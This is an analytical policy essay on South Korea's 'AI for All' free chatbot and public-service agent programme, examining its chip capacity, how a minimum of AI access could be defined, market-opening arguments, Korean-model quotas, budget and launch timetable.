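Kim has not said how large the minimum should be. The best guide is how much AI the government's chips could supply, which Nam estimated for the *Korea Times* in July, before the ministry had chosen the operators. According to Nvidia's benchmark data, one B200 can produce about 10,000 tokens a second when it runs Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model from the American company Meta. Nam assumed that an operator would have 256 chips. In a day of 86,400 seconds, they could produce:

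256 × 10,000 × 86,400 ≈ 221 billion tokens

Nam then assumed that each user asks four questions a day and gets a 500-token answer to each, or 2,000 tokens a day. Peak demand is six times the daily average. The operator needs enough chips to meet that peak, so over a whole day its users can consume only a sixth of the tokens the chips could produce, or about 37 billion. That is enough for 18.4 million daily users.

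An agent that reads documents, fills in forms and checks its own work needs far more tokens. If each user's agent used 100,000 a day, the same chips would serve only about 370,000 people.

The final award was smaller for two of the three operators. According to Ahn's *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시* (2026), the ministry gave 256 chips to the consortium it ranked first and 128 to each of the other two, but did not publish the ranking. The table applies Nam's method to those numbers.

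| Chips | Daily users at 2,000 tokens each | Daily users at 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (each of two operators) | 9.2 million | 180,000 |
| 256 (one operator) | 18.4 million | 370,000 |
| 512 (all three together) | 36.9 million | 740,000 |

A guarantee for everyone has to hold even if everyone claims it. If all 51 million residents used the service every day, the 512 chips could give each person about 1,450 tokens a day, or roughly three short answers. In practice, far fewer people will use it. The government is aiming for 5 million monthly users by the end of the year, according to Han and Shin (2026) in Edaily. If all of them used it every day, each could have about 14,700 tokens a day, or 29 short answers.

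Several of Nam's assumptions are optimistic. Operators rarely match a chipmaker's benchmark in everyday service. The calculation counts only the text the model produces, but chips must also process what users type or upload. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Nam points out that some Korean models have more than 500 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with Llama's 70 billion. Larger models are usually slower on each chip, but many modern designs use only a small part of the model for each token, so they lose less speed than their size suggests.

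Other assumptions understate the capacity. The operators must add their own computing, and agents can do much of their work at night, when few people are chatting. If demand were perfectly even, the 512 chips could support 4.4 million agent users instead of 740,000.

At the ministry's July briefing, a reporter asked whether 512 chips were enough. Ahn reports that Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, replied that they were enough to some extent for developing a chatbot with some public functions, because the operators would build on existing models. That answer is reasonable for development, but once the service is open, the number of chips it needs will depend on how many people use it and what they ask for.

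Under the ministry's rule, essential functions have no usage limit. An operator with a fixed number of chips can formally comply and still ration the service by making people wait or switching them to a smaller model when demand is high. A person's actual minimum would then be the service she gets at the busiest time of day.

### A minimum for a product that keeps changing

Any figure the government chose would soon be out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI that costs 10,000 won today would cost about 770 won in a year and 60 won in two.

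But people switch to better AI over time. The newest models can use far more computing on a hard problem, and an agent may run a model hundreds of times for a single task. Someone who always wants the best AI could therefore pay more each year even as the price of last year's AI falls sharply. A panel on the economics of tokens said that heavier use had also raised costs for users and providers, Asia Business Daily reports in *Token Costs Are Key to an AI-Driven Society* (2026).

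The government could set the minimum as a number of tokens. Tokens are easy to count, and a user could prove that she had received too few. But an operator could meet the minimum with its cheapest model. SK Telecom has one model with 500 billion parameters and another with 7 billion, and it could use either to meet a minimum of 2,000 tokens. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number may cover a full page of Korean in one and less in another.

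A minimum based on capability would avoid this problem. For example, the state might require an agent to find every benefit a person can claim, or a chatbot to explain a rental contract without serious mistakes. Falling prices would make this promise cheaper to keep each year. Somebody would have to test the services, though, and the ministry prefers to judge them by their popularity. Lee Jong-geun said that users' experience mattered more than benchmark scores and that user numbers could settle the question. User numbers can show which service people like, but a pensioner can't use them to prove that her agent fell below the minimum.

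A minimum set at a fixed capability can also become too low. A chatbot that writes a decent job application in 2026 may not help much in 2028 if other applicants have far better ones. Where people compete, the minimum has to rise as other people's tools improve.

South Korea already ties some welfare benefits to the national median income, such as the basic livelihood benefit, whose income line is 32 per cent of the median. A similar rule might guarantee everyone half as much AI as the median resident uses. In 2025 that would have been nothing, because more than half the population had never used generative AI. The government could use the median among users instead, but the minimum would then rise whenever users began using more, even if the extra use did them no good.

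For the public-service agents, a minimum based on capability makes the most sense. The state knows what the agents have to do, and a person who receives the right benefit loses nothing if her neighbour has a more capable agent. A minimum set relative to what other people have suits job applications and exams better, but it has no natural upper limit. DigitalToday reports that the science ministry intends to finish an AI basic society plan by the end of 2026. The ministry could specify there which kind of minimum it means.

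## The state that opens the market and then withdraws

Whatever minimum of AI access the government chose, somebody would have to keep supplying it for as long as people needed it. But Kim spends most of his post arguing that the state should help the market past "thresholds it cannot overcome on its own" (in Financial News's translation) and then step back.

### Three parties waiting for each other

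According to Kim, hospitals are waiting for looser rules, regulators for successful examples, and companies for clear demand. Kim says each decision is rational by itself, but together they stall the market. For example, a hospital considering software that looks for tumours in chest scans doesn't know who would be liable for a missed tumour, so it waits for rules. The regulator wants results from real hospitals before it writes any, and the developer won't pay for trials until hospitals say they will buy.

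Kim's promise that the state will withdraw depends on his description of the market as locked, not empty. In a locked market, the product and the buyers already exist, so a brief intervention could be enough. If the software didn't work, or no hospital wanted it, the market would last only as long as the public money did.

The newspapers' accounts of the post include no evidence that the market is locked, and figures from elsewhere are mixed. Jang Ji-yeon's policy paper cites an OECD finding that 28 per cent of Korean companies with ten or more employees had adopted AI, the highest rate among member countries. But nearly three-quarters had not, so the Korean market could still be locked, and other countries' markets even more so.

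But Kim Dong-won (김동원, 2026), in *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*, gives AI usage rates of 40 per cent for companies in the Seoul area and 18 per cent for companies elsewhere. Both groups have the same national regulators, so waiting for rules can't explain the gap. Differences in money, staff and type of business are more likely causes.

Kim's account fits hospitals and schools better, because a mistake there can hurt someone and the rules matter more. Government offices differ because the government writes their rules, employs their staff and would be the customer, so it can open that part of the market by deciding to.

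### The standstill as a game

Economists call this a coordination game. Suppose the hospital, the regulator and the company each pay 2 to move. Each gets back 5 if all three move, and nothing otherwise. The table shows the net payoff for one of them.

| What the other two do | It stays put | It moves | It moves and the state covers its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move | 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| At least one stays put | 0 | −2 | 0 |

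If all three stay put, none wants to move alone, because that would cost 2. If all three move, none wants to drop out, because it would give up 3. Both situations are therefore stable, although everyone prefers the second. If only two move, they lose money and the third would gain by joining them, so that arrangement doesn't last.

The hospital will risk moving if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that both the others will move, since 5 × 0.4 = 2. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to think each one is about 63 per cent likely to move (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4). With ten parties instead of three, it would have to think each of the other nine was about 90 per cent likely to move. When a market needs many organisations to act together, they can all stay put even if each is fairly optimistic about the others.

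If the state promises to cover the loss of any hospital that moves without both of the others, moving is safe. But a hospital that is certain nobody else will move still has no reason to, because it gets 0 either way. If the state instead promises slightly more than the loss, say 2.1, moving is better whatever the others do. All three then move, each gains 3, and the state pays nothing because no hospital has made a loss. The most it could have paid is 4.2, if two had moved and the third had refused.

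Deposit insurance works in much the same way. Savers who trust it have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, so the government seldom has to pay them. In the game, the state can even cancel its promise once everyone has moved, because nobody wants to go back. Kim's idea that the state should help and then leave makes sense on these assumptions.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee protects a hospital against being the only one to adopt the software, but it doesn't help a hospital that would lose money even if every hospital adopted it. Suppose the software saves doctors' time but the national health insurance pays no fee for using it, so the hospital gets back 1 instead of 5. The hospital would lose 1 every year, and the state would have to keep covering that loss. If the state stopped paying, the hospital would stop using the software.

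The same thing happens if the return depends on the state's own spending. Suppose 4 of the company's return of 5 comes from government contracts. The market looks healthy while the state is buying, but when the state stops, the company earns 1 on an effort that costs 2. Kim seems to recognise this danger, because he warns that a state that remains "the biggest customer" will tie the market to itself again.

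A guarantee also encourages parties to fake an attempt. A company could spend 0.5 on a token trial, claim the full 2 when nothing came of it, and profit by 1.5. If all three parties did this, the state would pay out 6 without opening the market. To prevent this, it would need to check that each party had made a serious attempt, which is hard to do from outside.

The regulator differs from the other two players in the game because patients suffer most of the loss if it approves the tumour software too early, and covering the regulator's costs does not protect them. Some of the waiting that Kim complains about may come from a regulator doing its job. Patients and doctors also have to want the software. Jung Hyun-jung similarly expects the success of AI for All to depend partly on how actively citizens use it.

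AI for All isn't a guarantee of this kind, because the government lends chips to the operators at the start, whether or not anyone later makes a loss. In the game, paying everyone's costs in advance would come to 6 even if the plan worked perfectly. The public-service agents are closer to what Kim calls "the side that truly opens the market", because the state takes on the risk of adopting first and creates examples, data and trust for others to use.

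The free chatbot is harder to justify as a way to open the market. Kim says that individuals already subscribe to chatbots, so the state would be giving away a product in the one part of the market that is open. The justification would have to be the right to AI or the protection of Korean developers.

It's also unclear how much a hospital could learn from the public agents, because an agent's success at fetching a residence certificate is little evidence that software can read a scan. SK Telecom plans something more relevant, a health assistant that explains people's check-up results and reminds them about repeat tests, according to Kim Dong-won. Even that assistant wouldn't settle who is liable for a missed tumour.

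### China and the referee

In Seo's quotations, Kim rejects China's method because it leads to state ownership and control. But he also draws a lesson from it. According to NewsTomato, he writes that if a state can make possible what the market could not, what was missing was someone to coordinate things first.

Kim says China's method includes free use for the whole population. AI for All does too, so the difference Kim has in mind must lie in what the state does afterwards. Jang Yu-mi suggests that South Korea goes further than China at the start. She says China concentrates on using AI in government services and helping companies pay for computing and models, and doesn't directly support a general-purpose AI service for everyone. Kim may have had another Chinese programme in mind, but doesn't name one in the published quotations.

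The choice of operators was a first test of Kim's rule that the state should stay open to newcomers and make companies compete on performance, and the scoring gave more weight to reach than to performance. According to Kim Dong-won, the judges gave up to 50 points for making the service accessible and winning users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry.

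This makes sense because a pensioner who already uses KakaoTalk every day is more likely to try a chatbot inside it than to install a new app, however clever the new app is. But a start-up can't compete on reach with companies that already have tens of millions of customers. Park Jong-jin (박종진, 2026), in *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열*, notes that KT and Kakao had both failed to reach the main round of the government's contest to build Korean models. Both were then chosen to run AI for All, partly on models from other companies. The choice may be sensible, since building a model and running a popular service take different skills, but it is an awkward start for a policy that is supposed to reward performance.

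Kim's comparison of the state to a referee doesn't quite fit either. In AI for All, the state has also picked three of the competing companies and lent them equipment. A referee also stays for the whole match, even when it is going well. If the state is to keep entry open and check that companies compete fairly, it will have a permanent job in this market, even after it stops spending money there.

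### The companies left outside

Park reports that in early August, Naver Cloud and the software company ESTsoft were also trying to assemble consortia. Neither leads any of the three winning consortia. They and other Korean developers now have to compete with free services that run partly on public chips. Jang Yu-mi reports worries that AI for All will concentrate chips and data in a few companies and take customers from private AI subscriptions. Economists call it crowding out when public spending displaces private business in this way.

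On current figures, there is little subscription revenue to displace. Most Korean users don't pay for AI, so they bring in no subscription fees whether they stay with ChatGPT or move to Kakao. Much of what the others pay goes to foreign companies.

The damage to businesses that don't exist yet could be greater. A start-up might want to charge 5,000 won a month for help with tax returns. Its investors would ask what happens if Kakao, whose consortium includes tax specialists, offers the same help free. They might refuse to invest even if Kakao never offers it.

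Lee Goo-soon's column *If AI Is Given Away for Free, Who Will Build the Industry?* (2026) raises this worry for the whole industry. Lee begins with reports that investors in the American AI company Anthropic are no longer satisfied with user numbers and want to know its revenue per token and per gigawatt of computing power. The ministry, by contrast, is willing to judge AI for All by user numbers. Millions of people may use a free service without showing that they would pay for it, so the operators could do well by the ministry's measure and still have no business when support ends.

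Supporters can answer that free use creates later customers. Someone who has never tried AI won't buy a subscription, but she might after a year of using a free agent for her shop's accounts. An industry source quoted by Jang Yu-mi suggests that putting Korean models into the portals and apps people already use would be a cheaper way to find such customers. Kakao and KT now do something close to this. The question of competition was still open in November, when Jung Sung-hoon (정성훈, 2026) asked in a headline, *정부가 키운 AI 플랫폼, 시장의 문은 열려 있을까*, whether the market would stay open around AI platforms that the government had built up.

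### Security of supply

Kim also wants Koreans to use Korean AI for national security reasons, since a foreign supplier could cut the country off, raise prices or change its policy. In Choi's report, he adds that the market would be built on an independent AI base. The government had already promoted the programme in these terms. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim Hyun-ah and Han Gwang-beom, 2026) describes AI for All as a core strategy for securing AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign companies.

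Officials use "sovereign AI" for two aims. The newspaper *Herald Business* (헤럴드경제) explained in early 2026 that the economic aim is to offer the world an alternative to American and Chinese models, and the security aim is to keep sensitive data in the country. A small, reliable model on a government computer could achieve the security aim while falling far short of the economic one.

Korean models would help with each of Kim's risks, but with some more than others. If an American company cut off South Korea, a Korean service could keep running, at least until it needed new chips. The government is lending the operators Nvidia chips, so part of the dependence on American companies has only moved from models to hardware. KT's consortium includes Rebellions, a Korean chip designer, and this may reduce the hardware dependence a little.

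The price argument is better, because a decent Korean alternative limits what a foreign company can charge even if most people never switch. Domestic supply also protects users from policy changes made abroad. But a Korean operator, though it has to obey Korean law, can still change its terms, and a later Korean government can end the programme.

Foreign models can also be made safer to rely on. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a Korean company that runs a copy on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer later withdraws the model. The company might not get the next version, though, and older models soon fall behind.

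South Korea can keep Korean AI in reserve, as countries do with emergency food, without most Koreans using it every day. But unlike stored food, a model improves with use. Lee Seung-hyun, a former official on the government's digital platform committee who now works for the AI company Liner, told Jang Yu-mi that Korean developers have less experience than global companies in running large-scale services. He wants Korean models to gain that experience with real users. On this view, people who use a weaker model today are helping to build a better reserve. It may be fair to ask this of citizens, but their use of the model is then a contribution to the country rather than a right they can claim from it.

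### If foreign models are better

Korean developers started far behind. Jang Ji-yeon's paper counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and one from South Korea. By mid-2025 the gap looked much smaller on at least one measure. Taewon Kim (2025), a research director at the National Information Society Agency, showed a chart in which LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored about 64 and the leading model, Grok 4, scored 73.

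The leading models have improved a great deal since then. In August 2026 Kim Dong-hwan, head of the Korean AI company 42Maru, told ZDNet Korea that Korean models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones, judging by benchmarks and tests with the public. He was describing models from the second stage of the government's model-building project, and expected them to compete directly with foreign models in December. By December the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was saying that AI for All was at 90 per cent of the level of paid foreign services.

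EXAONE's score in 2025 was 88 per cent of Grok 4's. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. But the field was moving so fast that even keeping the gap the same would have taken a lot of progress.

What 90 per cent means to a user depends on the task. Suppose a leading model gets 99 per cent of the steps in a job right and a weaker one 89 per cent. Someone who asks a single question will rarely notice the difference. But if an agent has to complete ten steps without an error, the leading model succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰) and the weaker one about 31 per cent (0.89¹⁰). Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Still, a small difference in quality matters most on long tasks, which are also the most likely to save people time or earn them money.

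AI for All doesn't stop anyone from using ChatGPT, so an extra free service can hardly make an experienced user worse off. The concern is for people who know no other AI. A 70-year-old who reaches SK Telecom's assistant by phone may not realise that another model would have explained her pension better. Kim bases the right on AI's power over people's opportunities. If that power is as great as he says, giving her the weaker model deprives her of some of the opportunity the right is meant to protect.

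Park Jong-jin (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* that under the ministry's rules, bidders scored higher for using more domestic models, and operators may use a foreign model only where no Korean one can replace it. A bidder that improved its answers with a foreign model could therefore lose points, even if it regained some for quality. A programme designed only around users would let operators choose whichever model gave the best answers, and prefer a Korean one when the difference was small.

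For the public-service agents, the steering probably does users little harm. An agent that helps people claim benefits needs access to government records and a good command of Korean official language, and a Korean operator may be better placed to have both. Bae seems to be relying on this sort of advantage. In Ahn Se-jun's (안세준) account of the September meeting, Bae told the operators that AI for All would struggle without new services and business models. He also admitted he was worried that people would see little difference from what telecoms and platform companies already offered.

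### Leaving a market and keeping a duty

If access to AI is a basic right, the state's duty should last as long as people need AI, just as a child's right to primary school doesn't lapse when private schools start to do well. But a state that sets out to open a market has failed if the market still needs its support twenty years later.

The state could keep both promises by no longer lending chips or choosing operators, while remaining responsible for anyone the market leaves out. South Korea treats food in roughly this way. But if the companies then began to charge, the state would owe free access only to people who couldn't pay, and AI would no longer be free for all.

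To keep access to AI free for everybody, the state must either keep paying or hope that the companies continue to find a free service worthwhile. In the second case, the state pays nothing while the companies continue, but it is still responsible for access. If they stop, it has to replace the whole service at once, perhaps after letting its own staff and contracts go.

Kim's published remarks include no test for when the market is working by itself. Suppose that in 2029 SK Telecom covers its costs by selling premium agents, Kakao breaks even, and KT wants to close its service. Someone who mainly wanted to open the market would be pleased, since two companies covering their costs is a good sign that it is open. But if the concern is the right to AI, the first questions are who was using AI through KT's television service and whether those people could manage with anything else.

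Kim writes, according to NewsTomato, that a government should not start something unless it can confidently design it to stand alone after support ends, and that once it has started, it must endure the long wait for results. AI for All doesn't clearly meet the first condition. Kim Dong-won reported in late August, after the government had chosen the operators, that nobody in South Korea or abroad had settled on a revenue model for such services, and that the government had not published the size or form of its support for 2027.

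He writes that the project should work towards self-sufficiency, but that if social responsibility also supports it, it won't easily collapse if it falls short of that goal. This support rests on his view that narrowing gaps can justify the spending by itself.

This is a reasonable defence of spending public money, since nobody asks a public library for a plan to become profitable. But it undermines the rule about starting, which is supposed to keep out projects that can't survive without help. A project that can always fall back on social responsibility will pass however weak its business plan is. The demand for patience makes this worse, because a failed service and one that is slow to succeed look alike for years.

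If the state can't let a right lapse, the operators can work out that they have less reason to look for paying customers and more power to ask for money, since threatening to close would put the government in a difficult position. Kim fears that the state will cling to specific companies, and declaring a right that only a few companies can fulfil makes that more likely.

His reply also describes social responsibility as supporting the project, when it is owed to people. If all three services failed, the government might look after pensioners better by buying them a commercial subscription, perhaps a foreign one, and paying somebody to teach them to use it. That would honour the right but abandon the attempt to build a Korean market. Rescuing the operators might continue that attempt without honouring the right.

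The *Electronic Times*, a newspaper that covers the technology industry, accepted the right to AI and wanted the state to do even less. Its editorial of 21 July called Kim's idea timely and named the right to AI, AI sovereignty and AI security as the country's most urgent tasks. It warned that South Korea could become technologically dependent on the global giants. But it wanted private companies to lead, with the government only taking early risks and opening public services and data. It argued that too much government involvement would leave the country unable to adapt quickly.

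This is a coherent industrial policy, but it leaves nobody responsible for fulfilling the right. Companies don't owe service to unprofitable customers, so if the state's role ends with early risks and open data, a farmer whom no company wants as a customer has nobody to turn to. The editorial's answer would presumably be that a thriving industry will reach the farmer eventually. That may well be true, but people usually claim a right so that they don't have to depend on such predictions.

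Kim wants the state to keep some roles permanently. His earlier July posts gave it lasting work in power grids, industrial sites and supply chains, and Financial News adds water, transmission networks and permits. He could also make the public-service agents a permanent part of public administration, and set an end date for supporting the general-purpose chatbots. The national AI action plan already treats securing AI models and building the AI basic society as separate areas of strategy, so funding the agents and chatbots separately would not be a large step.

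## What the free service guarantees and who pays for it

So far the government has funded the agents and the chatbots together. On 13 July 2026 the science ministry invited companies to bid to run AI for All and promised that the essential functions of both services would be free, with no limit on use.

### Who can use it, and for what

Accounts of the programme differ on who "everyone" is. Koh (2026) wrote in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an article on the government's English-language website, that "anyone in the country" could use the service. Mahoning Matters' *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026) describes it as a service for every citizen. The difference matters for South Korea's more than two million foreign residents, who can use the service under Koh's wording but perhaps not under Mahoning Matters'.

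In practice, access may depend on who can log in. KT's service will start with accounts from the web portal Daum, according to Ahn (2026), in *"여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥*. If the factory worker can open a Daum account, he can probably use KT's chatbot whatever the ministry means by "everyone". Korean law generally requires a parent's consent before a company processes the personal data of a child under 14, so a ten-year-old whose parents have no interest in AI may go without it.

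According to Ahn's report on the ministry's 21 July briefing, the chatbot should answer everyday questions, search for information and help write documents. The public-service agent should find benefits and services and apply for them on a person's behalf. Each operator must also offer its own specialised agent. Operators may charge for specialised and "advanced" functions or fund them with advertising.

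However, many tasks are both essential and advanced. Writing a letter to a landlord is clearly an essential use of a chatbot. Drafting a legal complaint from 200 pages of building records is also "writing a document", but it costs far more to run, and an operator would have good reason to call it advanced.

### What "unlimited" means, and for how long

TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026) reports that the government-supported plans will have no token limits. An operator that is short of chips can still switch people to a smaller model, and KT's consortium will choose between two models from the Korean company Upstage. Solar Pro 4 will handle complicated documents and reasoning, while the faster and cheaper Solar Mini 4 will sort and interpret simpler questions. This is a sensible saving, since a question about tomorrow's weather doesn't need the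 best model, but most users wouldn't know if KT also sent harder questions to the cheaper one.

The period for which the service was promised free changed during 2026. Kim Won-bae reports that at a Cabinet meeting before the ministry invited bids, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told President Lee that the service would be free through 2028 and that private companies would lead it afterwards. Lee replied that the government could guarantee a minimum for everyone and charge for upgrades. By July the ministry's terms were much closer to Lee's idea. According to Bahk, operators must keep the essential functions free even after the public computing runs out. Officials announced no end date for this requirement.

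*South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the publicly funded programme would run through 2030. The ministry has since planned to provide 250 billion won a year from 2027 until then, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026). Kim and Han report that the government will phase out support as operators find their own revenue, so funding may end sooner for successful ones.

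The companies have promised free access for longer than the government has planned to pay for it. This comes closer to what a right requires than Bae's original plan did, but it makes the right depend on what three groups of companies do after government funding ends.

### What the operators give and get

In 2026 the operators received chips and no cash, because the programme had no budget yet. They had to estimate for themselves how many people would come and what they would ask, and then make matching investments, according to Nam. Public support becomes much larger in 2027. Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, give this breakdown:

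| Purpose | Amount in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Leasing about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips | 170 billion won |
| Direct payments of 10 billion won to each consortium | 30 billion won |
| A shared fund to connect other developers' agents to the three services | 50 billion won |

Four years at this rate would cost 1 trillion won. The ministry's AI budget for 2027 is 9.42 trillion won, as Seo Hyo-bin (서효빈, 2026) reports in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. AI for All would get less than 3 per cent of it that year. The ministry plans to spend 15 times as much, 3.85 trillion won, on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips so that Korean developers can build models that compete with the world's best.

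The direct payments look smaller when divided among each consortium's members. SK Telecom's consortium has 20 companies, KT's has 17 and Kakao's has 15. If SK Telecom's group divided its 10 billion won equally, each company would get 500 million won, which would pay fewer than five experienced AI developers for a year at the average Korean salary.

The companies must therefore expect to gain something else. Besides the chips, they get links to government services and a chance to win customers from ChatGPT. They may also use people's conversations to improve their services if they get the users' consent or remove identifying details. According to Song, Bae told the Cabinet in December that the companies saw this as an opportunity they wouldn't get again.

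From March 2027, the ministry will divide the chips differently. Kim Kyung-man, who heads its AI policy bureau, said it would probably give more to consortia with more subscribers and more activity. This would reward operators for running a service that people like, but it could also take chips from an operator that had done more to include people who had no AI before. If a million older people phoned SK Telecom's assistant once a week while a million office workers used Kakao's all day, chips would move to Kakao, and SK Telecom would still have to serve its callers free with fewer chips.

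### The quotas for Korean models

At least half of the AI an operator uses must come from Korean models that meet the ministry's standard for independent training. At least 30 per cent must come from Korean models that other companies built. Kim and Han gave a different figure on 20 July, reporting that operators had to use at least 80 per cent domestic models.

The ministry's explanation the next day suggests that the two quotas overlap, though the 80 per cent may come from adding them together. Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, said that a company with no model of its own could take 50 per cent from other Korean developers and would then automatically meet the 30 per cent rule as well. If so, an operator with its own model could use it for 20 per cent, other Korean models for 30 per cent and foreign models for the remaining half. But the foreign share should be well below half, because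 a separate restriction limits foreign models to tasks such as very difficult reasoning or some work with images and sound. Kim and Han also describe 80 per cent as a level the government is aiming for, so it may be a target above the formal minimum.

Lee said the ministry was considering measuring each model's share by the tokens it produced, which can differ greatly from its share of requests. Suppose an operator sends 90 short questions to Korean models, which answer with 100 tokens each, and ten difficult tasks to a foreign model, which writes 2,000 tokens for each. The Korean models would handle 90 per cent of the requests but produce only 9,000 of the 29,000 tokens, or 31 per cent, so the operator would fail the 50 per cent rule.

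Counting tokens is a reasonable way to stop operators from using Korean models only for easy tasks. But it could hurt users, because a better foreign model helps most with difficult tasks. It also gives an operator a small reason to prefer a Korean model that writes long answers.

### From the call to the launch

The ministry chose the three consortia on 28 August, as it had planned, but other parts of the timetable slipped.

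| Step | Plan in July | What happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing operators | August | Done on 28 August |
| Beta test | From September, open to everyone if an operator was ready | Closed tests from October |
| General chatbot | December | Launch set for 15 December |
| Public-service agents | December | Some functions at launch, more during 2027 |

Lee Jong-geun admitted in July that the schedule was tight. The ministry wanted security checks with the data protection commission, the internet security agency and the national AI safety institute before the closed tests, so a month's delay was not surprising. KT planned to begin with a small group in October and add users and tasks in November. Song reports that at the start of December the test was still limited to people connected with the services. The operators were then going through a final review, according to The Korea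 Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

The service therefore has no public record of outages, waiting times or user numbers yet. The day after giving the Cabinet his figure of 90 per cent, Bae said the service would match those of global companies. The reports of these two claims do not describe any test that someone outside the ministry could repeat.

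TechSpot reported in August that the government had set no target for the number of users. A week later, Han and Shin reported that each consortium was aiming for 5 million monthly users by December, or up to 15 million in total. A launch on 15 December leaves about two weeks to attract them. Kakao might manage it, since 49 million people use its messenger and a person only has to open the service once to count as a monthly user. Because that threshold is so low, reaching the target would show little about whether the service had helped anyone.

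The delay to the agents is more serious than the delay to the beta, because the case for a right is strongest for an agent that finds a benefit and applies for it, and people will mostly have to wait for that. Park Yun-kyu, head of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which manages the programme, said in late November that AI for All would centre on chatbots in 2026 and add specialised agents for things such as train tickets and benefit alerts in 2027 (Choi Hyo-kyung [최효경], 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*).

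The first version of KT's service will concentrate on understanding questions and giving suitable answers, as Ahn reports in *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (2026). If a widow asks about housing support, the service should explain the scheme and who qualifies, then link to the government's website. It will show her how to complete the form, but she will have to enter most of her personal details and submit the application herself.

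KT has good reason for this caution. Lee Kyung-nam, who runs Daum's search business, said an agent could misunderstand someone and make a booking she didn't want. The consortium was still discussing with its partners who should authorise the final step. Bae says some agents linked to government systems will be available at launch, and he expects the finished version at the end of 2027.

### Whether the money is enough

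An official at an AI company told Nam in July that the timetable looked feasible, but it was unclear who would pay for tokens and how the service would support itself. Nam adds that beginners may have long conversations, and people who now pay for AI could bring their heaviest work to a free, unlimited service.

Internet companies could give away search and email because they used what they learned about people to sell advertising. The computing for a chatbot costs much more, and Kim Won-bae doubts that users' conversations bring in enough revenue to cover it, though they may help improve the chatbot.

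The ministry's main reply is the 2027 budget, which Gong Jin-ho said was sufficient. He also said that 2,000 chips could support about 10 million daily users. Money Today reports the figure as 10 million users *annually*, a far weaker claim, but Seo quotes Gong directly as saying daily.

Gong's estimate is fairly cautious for a chatbot, since it allows about 14 times as much computing per person as Nam's calculation. But that would not be enough for the government's larger ambition for 2027, an agent for every citizen. If each agent used 100,000 tokens a day, as in the earlier example, the 2,000 chips would serve about 2.9 million people.

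The service would also be expensive if it were widely used. At Gong's ratio, serving all of the roughly 23 million Koreans who already use generative AI every day would take 4,600 chips, which would cost about 390 billion won a year to lease. Serving all 51 million residents would cost about 870 billion won a year. Governments can normally limit a programme's cost by limiting its use, but the South Korean government has promised not to do that here.

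After 2030 the operators would need to replace the public money. If they sold a premium service for 10,000 won a month, they would need about 2.1 million subscribers to bring in 250 billion won a year, before the cost of serving them. That is about as many people as now pay for any AI service in South Korea, so the operators would have to win over nearly all of them or attract as many new ones. TechSpot cites a survey in which a quarter of the population pays for AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own survey.

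Falling prices are the best answer to this objection. If the cost of providing the same service halved every year, a service that costs 250 billion won in 2027 would cost about 31 billion in 2030, which the companies could probably afford. The price of a given level of performance has recently fallen much faster than that. But users won't be satisfied in 2030 with a chatbot from 2027, and the government has promised that the free service will improve.

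The opposition has attacked the programme more for overlap and liability than for its total cost. Seo Hyo-bin reports in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* (2026) that the National Assembly Budget Office found AI for All similar to two other public services: a platform for handling complaints and an AI assistant that the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao. The office also thought AI for All's agents closely resembled those of a new government team that builds AI services itself.

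Opposition lawmakers wanted to cancel that team's entire 2027 budget of about 6.8 billion won, but not AI for All itself. Kim Jang-kyom of the People Power Party, the main opposition party, argued that the team was wasteful partly because the government was already working with private companies on such services. The ministry plans to connect AI for All to the interior ministry's assistant rather than rebuild every function, which partly answers the objection about overlap.

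The National Assembly's plenary session took up the budget on 2 December. The next day, Kim Dong-won (김동원, 2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, still reported AI spending of 9.4 trillion won, the sum the ministry had proposed. Cancelling AI for All would have reduced the total to about 9.2 trillion, so the programme probably kept most or all of its money. People from industry and universities told Kim that the government should now buy more Korean AI itself, because development funding doesn't create customers.

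### The free service and the paid one

Bae wants the free service to give people what foreign companies charge for. The ministry also wants the operators to support themselves by selling something better. These aims conflict, because an operator that needs 2 million subscribers can get them only if that many people think the free version isn't good enough.

The operators could resolve this by keeping the free service as a good chatbot and charging extra for the personal assistants planned from 2027. A shopkeeper with the free version could ask how to claim a tax deduction, while her competitor would pay for an assistant that found every deduction, prepared the return and warned him when he was short of cash. Both would have access to AI, but the gap between them could be wider than that between users of free and paid chatbots today.

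Gong said that access would stay free as services became more sophisticated, which suggests that the ministry doesn't want the free service to fall behind the paid ones. But the rules let operators charge for advanced functions, so the free service could fall behind unless somebody keeps moving functions from the advanced list to the essential one.

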